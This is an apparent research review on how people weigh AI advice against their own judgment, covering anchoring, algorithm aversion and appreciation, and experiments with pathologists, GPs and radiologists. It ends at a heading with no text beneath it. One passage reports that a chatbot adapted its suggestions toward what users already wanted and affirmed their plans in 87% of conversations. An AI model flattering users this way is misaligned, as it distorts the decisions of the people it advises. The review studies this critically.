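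Collins makes this objection to a 2022 paper by Rastogi and colleagues, who proposed that anchoring bias prevents people from working well with AI. Their participants, recruited online, predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples that matched this figure. In the main part of the first experiment, the AI was right only 58% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its 36 predictions.

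In a second experiment, the AI was right about 60% of the time. People with advice did worse than people without it when the AI was wrong, and much better when it was right. Rastogi and colleagues took the worse results as evidence that anchoring bias reduces accuracy. Collins replies that participants could have avoided those results only by ignoring the AI completely, which would have been unreasonable given what the researchers had told and shown them. He thinks the usual problem is "insufficient anchoring", because people often depart from AI estimates that are better than their own. In data from a 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, he found that participants who chose to use a forecasting model and were allowed to change ten of its forecasts made the forecasts worse.

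Collins is right that these experiments don't demonstrate a bias. But even an informative AI estimate might also pull experts toward it for reasons unrelated to the information it carries. An expert might move 50% of the way to the AI's estimate, 40% because they trust it and 10% because they would have moved that far toward any number. Collins accepts that if an irrelevant number affects someone's answer at all, they have adjusted too little. This pull could matter even if experts generally trust AI too little, because it would also affect them when they know an estimate is worthless. For instance, a pathologist might see that the software has analysed the wrong part of the slide and still give an answer closer to its estimate than if they had never seen that estimate.

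### Advice that people know is useless

Researchers can test for this pull by giving people advice and telling them it is useless. The right weight on the advice is then zero, so any consistent movement toward it is too much, and researchers don't need to work out how accurate the advisor is.

In four experiments, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017, *On the inability to ignore useless advice*) found that judges systematically moved their estimates toward advice presented as useless.

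Some judges might have done this on purpose because they doubted the description or thought that any second opinion deserved a little weight. That would be a mistaken belief about the advice, and no evidence of a pull from the number itself. Schultze and colleagues controlled for intentional use, and the effect remained. This control relies on a measure of people's intentions, which may be inaccurate if people don't notice what influences them. Schultze and colleagues also found that the pull from anchoring did not depend on the quality of the advice.

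Misjudging the quality of advice does seem to play some part. In the earlier experiments reported in *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("The overuse of invalid advice"), Schultze (2010) told judges that the "advice" consisted of random computer-generated numbers with no validity, yet they did not discount it completely. He attributed this partly to judges overestimating how valid the numbers were, and the rest to selective recall, the mechanism that Röseler and colleagues consider refuted. The evidence that useless advice influences people is stronger than the evidence about why it does.

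These results and the finding that people give advice too little weight can both be true of the same person, even though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose any number moves someone's estimate 10% of the way toward it, and on top of that the person deliberately gives advice half the weight it deserves. Useless advice, which deserves a weight of 0, gets 0.1. Very good advice that deserves 0.8 gets 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. This person gives too much weight to advice that deserves less than 0.2 and too little to advice that deserves more.

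A researcher who studied this person's use of a good AI would find underreliance, even though anchoring caused a fifth of their movement toward the AI's estimate. Removing the anchoring would also make the person less accurate. If their typical error is 10, the AI's is 5 and the errors are independent, reducing the weight on the AI's estimate from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the typical error of the final estimate from 5.6 to 6.3. Anchoring partly offsets the person's distrust when the AI is good, but it does harm when the AI's estimates should get little or no weight.

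### Whether expertise protects people

Professional experience does not make people immune to anchoring. In a study published in 1987, Northcraft and Neale gave estate agents property listings with different asking prices. The agents had an average of seven to nine years of experience, but the asking prices influenced their valuations as much as they influenced undergraduates' valuations, according to Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*. Unlike the students, most of the agents denied that the asking prices had influenced them.

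This is weaker evidence of anchoring than it may seem, because sellers tend to ask more for better houses, which gives agents some reason to take the asking price into account. But the agents relied on it as much as the students did, which is stronger evidence because people who know the market should need the asking price less.

Random numbers avoid this problem. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked experienced legal professionals to choose criminal sentences after encountering a sentencing demand. In one study, the demand came from an irrelevant source. In another, the researchers told participants that it was random, and in a third, participants produced it themselves by throwing dice. Requarth notes that the dice were loaded, which let the researchers control the numbers. The sentences moved toward the demand in all three studies. This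 resembles a test with useless advice, except that the participants were professionals making a familiar kind of decision.

Other legal experiments find anchoring too. Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, some legal professionals and some lay people. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one. The second figure is probably larger because those studies compare a high anchor with a low one, so the difference includes the effects of both. The researchers also found signs of publication bias, which could make both averages too high.

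Many of the numbers in these legal studies were informative, such as the damages a plaintiff demanded, so the averages don't measure how strongly a throw of the dice affects a sentence. Since *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports reduced or no effects for random numbers across the wider literature, dice may influence legal professionals less than the 2006 experiments suggest.

Knowledge seems to reduce anchoring somewhat. In the metastudy of 1,968 people, those who felt they knew more about the subject anchored less, and *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the large meta-analysis, also lists knowledge among the factors associated with weaker effects. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results for estate agents and lawyers. They know their fields well, but many house prices or prison terms can seem defensible for the same case. Expertise may protect people better when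 it narrows the range of plausible answers, as it might for a pathologist who can count the cells.

### One's own estimate as an anchor

Experts can also anchor on their own first estimate, staying closer to it than its accuracy justifies. When an expert makes an estimate before seeing the AI's, both numbers may therefore pull the final estimate in opposite directions, and the weight of advice measures only the net effect.

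*When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the *Journal of Management Studies* in 2026, examines this in six experiments on corporate credit ratings. An earlier conference paper by the same team, *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (Lee, Woo and colleagues), describes two such experiments in detail. A total of 257 business students in South Korea rated 30 companies on a 20-step scale in three sessions over about two months. They gave a first rating, saw the AI's rating and decided whether to revise their own.

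The AI was more accurate than the students, but they revised only 2,520 of their 7,710 ratings, or about a third. Some of the other ratings presumably matched the AI's already. Students who moved further toward the AI's rating also tended to be more accurate. Unlike most studies of AI advice, this one gives some evidence about how far people should have moved. It suggests that the students stayed too close to their own estimates, so any anchoring was mainly on their own numbers.

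This behaviour is hard to distinguish from egocentric discounting. But Soll and Mannes's comparison of people's own estimates with other people's suggests that ownership matters and that anchoring isn't the whole explanation.

Students were more likely to revise their ratings when they disagreed more with the AI, but the size of the disagreement had little effect on what share of the distance they moved. In the experiment without any further information, each additional step between a student's rating and the AI's raised the chance of a revision by about 7 percentage points. Among students who did revise, the share of the distance they moved fell by only about 0.2 percentage points per step, which is statistically significant but too small to matter much. The pattern fits the airline-distance experiment, in which students mostly ignored advice that was close to their own estimates.

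In the other experiment, students also saw the company's credit score from the previous year before they made their first rating. *The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' summary for the *Journal of Management Studies*, reports that this made first ratings less similar to the AI's. But when the previous year's score was close to the AI's rating, students were much more likely to follow the AI.

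The researchers treat last year's score as a second anchor, but it is also evidence, since a company's finances are usually related to those of the year before. Agreement between two sources is a good reason to trust both, unless they tend to make the same mistakes. People who follow an AI more closely when last year's score supports it may therefore be reasoning well.

Over the three sessions, people's first ratings became more similar to the AI's. They made these ratings before seeing the AI's rating of the company, so that rating can't have anchored them. They had probably learned something about how the AI rates companies, helped by feedback on accuracy after each session. One version of the AI also learned from the users' ratings, so some of the convergence may have come from changes in the AI.

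Weight of advice misses this kind of learning because it measures only how much an expert's estimate changes after the first one. An expert who has worked with an AI for months may hardly change their estimate when they see the AI's, because what they have learned from it already shapes their first estimate.

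## Whether people treat advice from AI differently from human advice

People discount advice from other people too, so an expert who gives an AI's estimate little weight may not be reacting to the fact that it came from an AI. To test whether the source matters, researchers give two groups identical advice and change only the label. Suppose two groups of pathologists estimate that 40% of the cells on a slide are tumour cells, then see advice of 60%. One group is told the advice comes from an AI system and settles on 46%, a weight of 0.3. The other is told it comes from a colleague and settles on 50%, a weight of 0.5. Giving the same advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm is called algorithm aversion, and giving it more weight is called algorithm appreciation.

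Neither term implies that people give the advice the right weight. If the advice deserved a weight of 0.8, both groups relied on it too little. A difference between the groups isn't necessarily a bias, because people can reasonably use the label to judge how accurate the advice is. Someone who has good reason to think that AI systems read slides better than colleagues do should give more weight to the AI.

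### Losing confidence after seeing errors

In *Algorithm Aversion*, the best-known study of the subject, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the term for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. They wanted to know why people do this, given decades of evidence that simple statistical models usually forecast better than people.

In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used real application data to predict past students' percentile ranks among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and saw their own errors, some saw the model's errors, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within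 five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model, even if they had also seen their own forecasts. Among those who had seen both, the participants' practice forecasts were off by 26.7 percentiles on average and the model's by 23.1. Yet they rated their confidence in the model at 2.63 out of 5, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts. The two groups were almost equally confident in their own forecasts, at 2.66 and 2.70.

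It was reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model, because its average error of 23 percentiles was large and probably worse than they expected. Their mistake was to judge their own larger errors more leniently. This also cost them money, since across all participants the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 and their own $1.38.

The other studies gave similar results. In two of them, a total of 1,446 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Their errors were almost twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model's forecasts still made people less likely to choose it. The effect also appeared in a study where participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in their own work can't be the whole explanation.

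*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) describes a later experiment by Dietvorst and Bharti that suggests another reason. People became less sensitive to each additional unit of error as errors grew. Someone who cares more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a near miss than about the difference between two bad forecasts may prefer an erratic forecaster who is occasionally exactly right. In the admissions task, however, this would have been a poor reason to reject the model, because its forecasts also fell within five percentiles of the truth more often.

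### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, did use the label test in a series of judge-advisor experiments and found the opposite of aversion. In the first three experiments, the advice was the average of many earlier participants' answers. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully attribute the advice either to people or to an algorithm. In the experiment in the fourth row of the table, the human advisor was a single participant.

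| Task | People compared | Weight with human label | Weight with algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a person in a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much someone would like a date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Photograph again, one human advisor | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

For the first and third tasks, the difference between labels was a little over 0.4 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The result of the dating experiment surprised specialists. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict it, the researchers expected human advice to get 14 percentage points more weight.

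Participants gave advice from algorithms more weight than advice from people, but still too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advisor was one person drawn at random from a pool of 314, while the algorithm used the estimates of all 314. Participants gave the person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34. The right weights were about 0.5 and 1, so they underweighted the algorithm by more. The algorithm should have received nearly full weight even if everyone tended to err in the same direction, because the average would contain the same shared error as one person's estimate but almost none of the random error.

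### National security professionals

In another experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 301 lay people recruited online with 70 US national security professionals, mostly government employees or contractors. Everyone estimated the weight of the person in the photograph and the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric vehicles in 2016, a North American or European government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and the United Kingdom formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. Advice on the events came from a forecasting tournament, and the researchers attributed it either to the tournament's forecasters or to an algorithm.

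Lay people again gave more weight to advice with the algorithm label. The professionals gave little weight to advice with either label, less than the 30% or so that the researchers considered typical of advice experiments. Because they discounted human advice heavily too, their result isn't algorithm aversion in the sense of the label test. Unlike the lay people, they did not give more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, although the statistical evidence for this difference between the groups was modest (*p* = 0.025).

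The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of an event happening and not happening. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. The professionals and lay people were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as human, but the lay people were more accurate when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by discounting the algorithm.

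The evidence for that cost is thinner than the evidence that they discounted the advice. It comes from three events, and the advice was good for only some of them:

| Event | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla deliveries | 20% | Did not happen | 0.08 |
| Cyber sanctions | 12% | Happened | 1.55 |
| UK starts to leave the EU | 54% | Happened | 0.42 |

The advice had an average Brier score of 0.68, so answering 50% to every question would have beaten it. The sanctions came only two days before the deadline, so 12% may have been a sensible forecast, but a professional who started at 30% and moved halfway to the advice would have worsened their score on that question from 0.98 to 1.25. The lay people's advantage therefore depends on how far their first forecasts were from the advice on all three questions, and three different events could easily have produced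 another result.

Other research has found something similar. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people with expertise in a subject relied less on an algorithm and performed worse as a result.

### Why aversion and appreciation are compatible

Participants in the two sets of experiments knew different things about the algorithm. Those in the experiments by Logg and colleagues never saw how accurate it had been. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen no forecasts were also more confident in the model than in the human forecaster, and confidence in the model fell only after people saw it make mistakes. People may therefore start with high expectations of algorithms and react strongly when one falls short.

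People are also less likely to choose an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgment. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had seen no earlier forecasts, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Their confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both cases. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore the usual preference for one's own estimate. The label test removes the effect of this preference by comparing two outside advisors.

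People also seem to trust algorithms less with questions of personal taste. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's. In the dating experiment, people gave the algorithm more weight on a very personal subject, but they were predicting a stranger's taste rather than their own.

A meta-analysis by Qin, Lu and colleagues, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), tests a more general explanation. It predicts that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task does not require attention to an individual's circumstances. According to MIT Sloan, the analysis combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants and found the predicted pattern. For example, people tended to prefer AI for predicting sales. Coders rated each study for capability and the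 need for personal treatment, so the analysis compares settings and does not show what individual participants believed.

If this explanation is right, much of algorithm appreciation comes from beliefs about accuracy, so it may change quickly as AI systems improve. An expert who thinks every patient or client is unusual may reject AI even while believing it is accurate on average.

Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 440 effects from 76,142 people in two decades of research on consumers. It found a slight average aversion to AI, about 0.2 standard deviations, but concludes that the aversion depends strongly on context, is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it. Both analyses include people's attitudes toward AI, so neither average predicts how much weight someone will give an AI's number.

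### Two AI advisors at once

An expert may consult a second AI system, for instance by asking a chatbot about an estimate from their employer's software. In a forecasting game run by Liu and Sinchaisri, 69 participants acted as city managers and predicted figures such as the number of applications to a grant programme. In some rounds they saw forecasts from both an "enterprise AI" and a "personal AI". In the pooled regression, the weights were 0.37 on the enterprise AI's forecasts, 0.28 on the personal AI's and 0.35 on the participants' own first forecasts.

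When the same participants saw only the enterprise AI's forecast, they gave it a weight of 0.65, also leaving 0.35 for their own. Adding a second AI therefore seems to have split the weight on AI advice between the two systems without increasing the total. That would be sensible if the two tend to make the same errors. But the tasks differed between rounds and each result comes from only 138 forecasts, so the matching totals may be a coincidence.

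The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether people treat human and AI advice differently, because the sources appeared with different tasks in a fixed order, which mixes the effect of the label with the effect of the task.

The weights also apply only to advice that people see. In later rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's forecast. They succeeded in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character code, and 20 of the 69 never saw the forecast in these rounds. An AI that experts must open separately could have little influence even if they trust it when they use it.

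Liu and Sinchaisri also tried using one advisor to cancel the other's error. If the true figure was 500 and the personal AI's forecast was 560, they set the enterprise AI's forecast to 440, so that a participant who averaged the two would be exactly right. Participants' average error was 24.9 with this adjustment and 30.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors remained partly because participants still gave some weight to their own forecasts. Outside an experiment, an advisor would not know the true figure, so it could not calculate the adjustment this way.

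### Chatbots that give reasons

In most experiments on advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, participants see only a number. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people what an algorithm was, the most common answers described mathematics, equations or calculations. People may think of chatbots differently, but there is some evidence that they favour advice from chatbots too. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students estimated how much of a fake news article a human had written, and relied more on advice from ChatGPT than on advice from other students. They also relied more on linguistic experts than on other students, so people may give more weight to any advisor they think knows more than a fellow student.

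Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, compared live conversations with AI and human advisors. The study had 572 participants, some of whom acted as the human advisors. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without a discussion.

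People rated the chatbot as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisors, and its advice as more convincing, each by about 0.9 standard deviations. That is roughly twice the effect of the label in the experiments by Logg and colleagues. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The results are compatible with the chatbot reducing donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect.

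The chatbot's higher ratings are not evidence that people value advice more because it comes from an AI, since the chatbot and the human advisors gave different advice. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisors wrote 65. It also gave more facts and justified its recommendations more often. A person who wrote equally detailed replies might have earned the same ratings. Researchers could check this by showing people the same conversation with the advisor labelled as either an AI or a human.

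When advisors suggested an amount, the average was about £36 for both chatbot and human, so people who followed either would have donated about the same. The similar donations therefore don't show that people ignored the advice. The experiment mainly shows that an advisor's ratings are a poor guide to its effect on decisions. It can't show whether people relied on the advice too much, because the donation decision had no correct answer, unlike a diagnosis or a forecast.

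A more basic difference between a chatbot and a labelled number is that a chatbot can adapt its advice to the person. When Maier and colleagues asked the same model directly how to divide the £97 prize, it gave all the money to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, its suggestions were much closer to what people already wanted to do. It affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors.

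This makes the weight of advice harder to interpret, because the measure assumes that the advice does not depend on the judge's first estimate. Suppose a pathologist tells a chatbot that their estimate is 40%. The chatbot would have answered 60% on its own but now suggests 50%, and the pathologist settles on 45%. The weight of advice is 5 / 10 = 0.5, but the pathologist has moved only a quarter of the way to the chatbot's independent estimate. They may also become more confident because the two estimates were close, even though their own estimate caused part of the agreement.

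An advisor's reasons could lead people to give its advice more weight, because they show how the advisor reached its answer. They could also give people grounds to reject the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with an AI's recommendation from agreement with its reasons. The 121 participants completed a questionnaire that measured their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors. One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For someone who valued kindness over achievement, one advisor recommended the party because going would show care for the friend. Another recommended it because it would strengthen the person's reputation. The third recommended staying home, on the grounds that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

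Participants chose the advisor that shared their reasons but made the opposite recommendation in 40% of cases, the one that matched on both in 31%, and the one that matched only on the recommendation in 29%. They may have wanted a different view that still took their values seriously. However, the researchers used the questionnaire to infer which option each person favoured rather than asking them, so some participants may have agreed with the supposedly opposite recommendation.

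The preference also depended on what the advisor would do. When participants chose advisors for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates, they no longer clearly preferred any of the three. They declined to use any advisor in 12% of cases when the advisor would only give advice, but in 38% when it would act for them on the same tasks. Park and colleagues measured which AI advisor people chose and did not offer a human one, so their results don't show how much weight people give AI advice or whether they prefer it to human advice.

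The older findings probably apply best when a chatbot gives a single figure and the user has no record of its accuracy. The loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues found may be less common in conversations, because their participants saw the true answer after every practice forecast, while a chatbot's user may never learn that a fluent explanation was wrong. Professionals may also react differently from the students and online participants in most of these experiments, because professionals can check a chatbot's reasons against their own knowledge of the field.

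## How far experts' estimates shift toward AI numbers

In some studies, pathologists, general practitioners (GPs) and radiologists saw an AI's number for the kind of estimate they make at work. The pathologists and GPs ended up about halfway between their own estimates and the AI's, while the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

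Rosbach and colleagues compared 28 pathology experts' estimates for 20 images without AI help and, two weeks later, with it. Fifteen of the experts had more than 15 years of experience. The AI's display included its percentage estimate and markings on the cells it had detected. In both rounds, the experts judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
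|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Regression weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Regression weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Across all 560 estimates made with the AI, the weights were 0.55 on the expert's first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. Average error fell by about 17%.

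Rosbach and colleagues describe the weight of 0.44 as a moderate anchoring effect, but it is anchoring only if the experts should have given the AI's estimates less weight than that. The AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's unaided estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234, so by this rough count the two were about equally accurate. If their errors were independent, the experts should have given the AI's estimates a weight of about a half.

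The researchers also counted how often experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% cut-off for DNA sequencing between their first and second estimates, which happened in 67 of the 560 cases. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake. The other 38 were negative consultations, in which the expert gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. These made up 7% of all cases, within the range of 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. The percentage doesn't show how often experts gave in when they were right and the AI was wrong, because in most of the 560 cases this mistake wasn't possible.

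More switches did harm than good (38 versus 29) even though average error fell, which can happen because most improvements don't cross the cut-off. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance, especially since all the switches came from the same 20 images.

The countdown did not make harmful switches more frequent. The experts made 19 with it and 19 without it. After these switches, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes the errors more severe, but the errors varied too much for 19 cases in each condition to establish this.

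### What a second look changes by itself

A more basic problem is that the experts don't make a second estimate without AI. Part of any expert's error is random and won't recur two weeks later. If a pathologist's first estimate was far too high, the second will probably be lower even without AI, and so closer to both the truth and an accurate AI's estimate.

This can produce a large regression weight on the AI without any influence. Suppose the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of 25 points. The expert and the AI each have a typical error of 15 points, their errors are independent, and the expert makes completely new errors at the second reading. The best prediction of the second reading is then the best guess at the truth from the two earlier numbers. In that guess, the weight on the AI's estimate is

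$$\frac{1/15^2}{1/25^2 + 1/15^2 + 1/15^2} \approx 0.42$$

The weight on the expert's first estimate is also 0.42. This regression would give the AI a weight close to the 0.44 in the pathology study, even though the expert received no AI advice.

Real experts also repeat some of their errors. Tumour cells are often larger than the inflammatory cells around them, so a pathologist who judges by area instead of number will overestimate the proportion of tumour cells in the same image both times. The weight on the unseen AI falls to 0.21 if half of the expert's error variance repeats in this way, and to zero if all of it does.

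We don't know how much of the pathologists' error was random, but experts in another field were quite inconsistent over a similar interval. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating did not change significantly, but the reliability of individual ratings was only 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating both times. A person's rating had to change by more than 4.4 points on the 0-to-10 scale before the change was clearly more than noise. Pathologists may be more consistent, because the share of tumour cells in an image is a fact, while the quality of an idea is partly a matter of taste.

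A control group that repeated the task without the AI would show how much weight the regression gives to AI estimates that the experts never saw. If that weight is *c*, and experts with the AI form a fresh impression and then move a share *w* of the way to its estimate, the regression weight on the AI will be *c* + *w*(1 − *c*). The observed weight of 0.44 would then imply a real shift (*w*) of 0.29 if *c* were 0.21, but only 0.03 if *c* were 0.42.

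The fall in average error is better evidence that the AI influenced the pathologists. A second unaided reading replaces old random errors with new ones, so it should be about as inaccurate as the first unless practice helps. In the example above, an expert would have to move about a fifth of the way to the AI's estimate to reduce their typical error by 17%. The pathologists therefore probably used the AI, but how much they relied on it is uncertain.

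The effect of time pressure is uncertain for the same reason. The countdown made the unaided estimates about 13% less accurate. If the expert's first reading in the example becomes 13% noisier, the calculated weight on the AI rises from 0.42 to 0.47, even though the expert never sees its estimate. The observed rise, from 0.41 to 0.48, was only slightly larger. Rosbach and colleagues' normalised measure of reliance rose significantly, from 0.48 to 0.54, but it would also rise if hurried experts were less consistent. They cite some studies in which people relied more on automation when rushed and others in which they relied less. A countdown for each image may also differ from ordinary time pressure in a laboratory, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

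A control group would also help interpret the switches. An expert who says 24% one day and 27% two weeks later has crossed the cut-off without any advice. If experts working alone switched from a right answer to a wrong one 20 times on images the AI got wrong, we could attribute only about 18 of the 38 harmful switches to the AI.

### GPs estimating cancer risk

Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, largely avoided this problem by asking for the second estimate immediately. They gave 157 British GPs descriptions of 20 imaginary patients with symptoms that could indicate colorectal cancer. For each one, the GPs estimated how many of 100 patients with the same symptoms and risk factors would have the disease. They then saw their answer again alongside the risk score from QCancer, an algorithm already included in GPs' software. GPs who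 wanted to keep their answer had to retype it, so that nobody would keep it just to save effort.

The average weight of advice was 0.54, compared with 0.39 in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues. Only 9 of the 3,140 second estimates were further from the algorithm's score than the same GP's first estimate. If GPs had been changing their minds at random, many more estimates would have moved away from the score, so the score almost certainly caused most of the movement.

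The GPs' average of 0.54, like the averages from lay people, describes the group better than it describes a typical response. GPs kept their own estimate in 29% of cases, adopted the algorithm's in 27%, and moved between 40% and 60% of the way toward it in only 12%.

Pálfi and colleagues say their result challenges the idea that people discount advice, because the GPs gave the algorithm's estimates about as much weight as their own. But the GPs probably should have given it much more than half the weight. Its developers had derived it from the records of 2.5 million patients, and the descriptions contained almost no relevant information that it didn't use, so the GPs had little to add. Their first estimates differed from the algorithm's by 16.5 percentage points on average, even though the algorithm put the risk at about 4% or less for half the patients. Unless the algorithm was badly wrong,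 most of that difference was the GPs' error, and they would have done better to adopt its score nearly every time. With a real patient, a lower weight could be right because the GP might notice weight loss or know the person's history.

Half of the GPs read how the algorithm's developers had built it and that it gave cancer patients a higher score than other patients about 90% of the time, but they did not move detectably further toward its estimates than the other GPs. GPs who gave a narrower range around their first estimate moved fewer percentage points, which Pálfi and colleagues interpret as more confident doctors using the advice less. But a GP who estimates a risk of 3% will usually give a narrower range than one who estimates 40%, and will often have less distance to move. The result therefore doesn't show that confident GPs gave the algorithm less weight.

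These shifts in estimated risk rarely reversed the GPs' referral decisions. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, report that the same GPs changed how inclined they were to refer in 26% of cases, but reversed their decision in only 3%. A GP who refers anyone with a risk above 3%, for example, would still refer a patient after lowering the estimate from 30% to 15%.

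### Radiologists combining two readings of an X-ray

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran a larger experiment with 227 professional radiologists and X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability that each patient had various chest conditions. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. They judged accuracy by comparing the radiologists' estimates with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

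One group of 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients under all four combinations, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The order varied, so some unaided readings came after readings with the AI, and any effect of seeing an X-ray again was not limited to the AI condition. These radiologists' reports moved toward the AI's prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. Another group of 35 radiologists all read the cases first without the AI and then with it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this design, like the one in the pathology study, can't separate the effect of the AI from that of a second reading.

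The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing patients' clinical histories reduced their error by 4%.

To find out why, the researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly. They worked with odds, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. New evidence multiplies the odds, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

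$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{AI factor}) + d \cdot \log(\text{own odds})$$

The AI factor is the number by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. For the ideal reader, the weights *b* and *d* are both 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a condition at 20%, and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by eight. The ideal reader would raise the odds from 0.25 to 2, which is a probability of 67%. A radiologist with the estimated weights would raise the probability only to 34%.

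Random error in the radiologist's own reading could have distorted these weights, as it could in the pathology study. Agarwal and colleagues reduced this distortion by using other radiologists' readings of the same X-rays, which reflect the information in the image but not that radiologist's random error. Ignorance of the AI's abilities does not fully explain the low weight radiologists gave it. Before they started, they saw figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 example cases, and in a survey at the end only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

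Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain why the radiologists failed to improve, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists also wrongly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose 15% of patients have a condition and the AI estimates a 30% chance that a particular patient has it. Taken alone, this is evidence for the condition, because it is twice the usual rate. But the radiologist has already noticed a suspicious shadow on the X-ray. If the AI usually estimates 50% for patients with such a shadow, 30% is a reason for the radiologist to lower their own estimate. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as separate from the evidence of the shadow will raise their own estimate instead.

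The radiologists' reports fit this explanation. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their probabilities on average, while the ideal reader would have lowered them. The researchers also sorted the cases by what would happen to someone who treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence:

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of cases | Change in radiologists' average error with AI |
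|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 22% | +4.2 points |

The gains and losses almost cancel out, which explains how the AI could influence radiologists without improving their average accuracy. The same mistake would be hard to see in the weight of advice. A radiologist who starts at 20%, sees the AI's 30% and settles on 23% has a modest weight of 0.3, but has moved the wrong way if the AI's prediction was really a reason to go below 20%.

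### Professionals outside medicine

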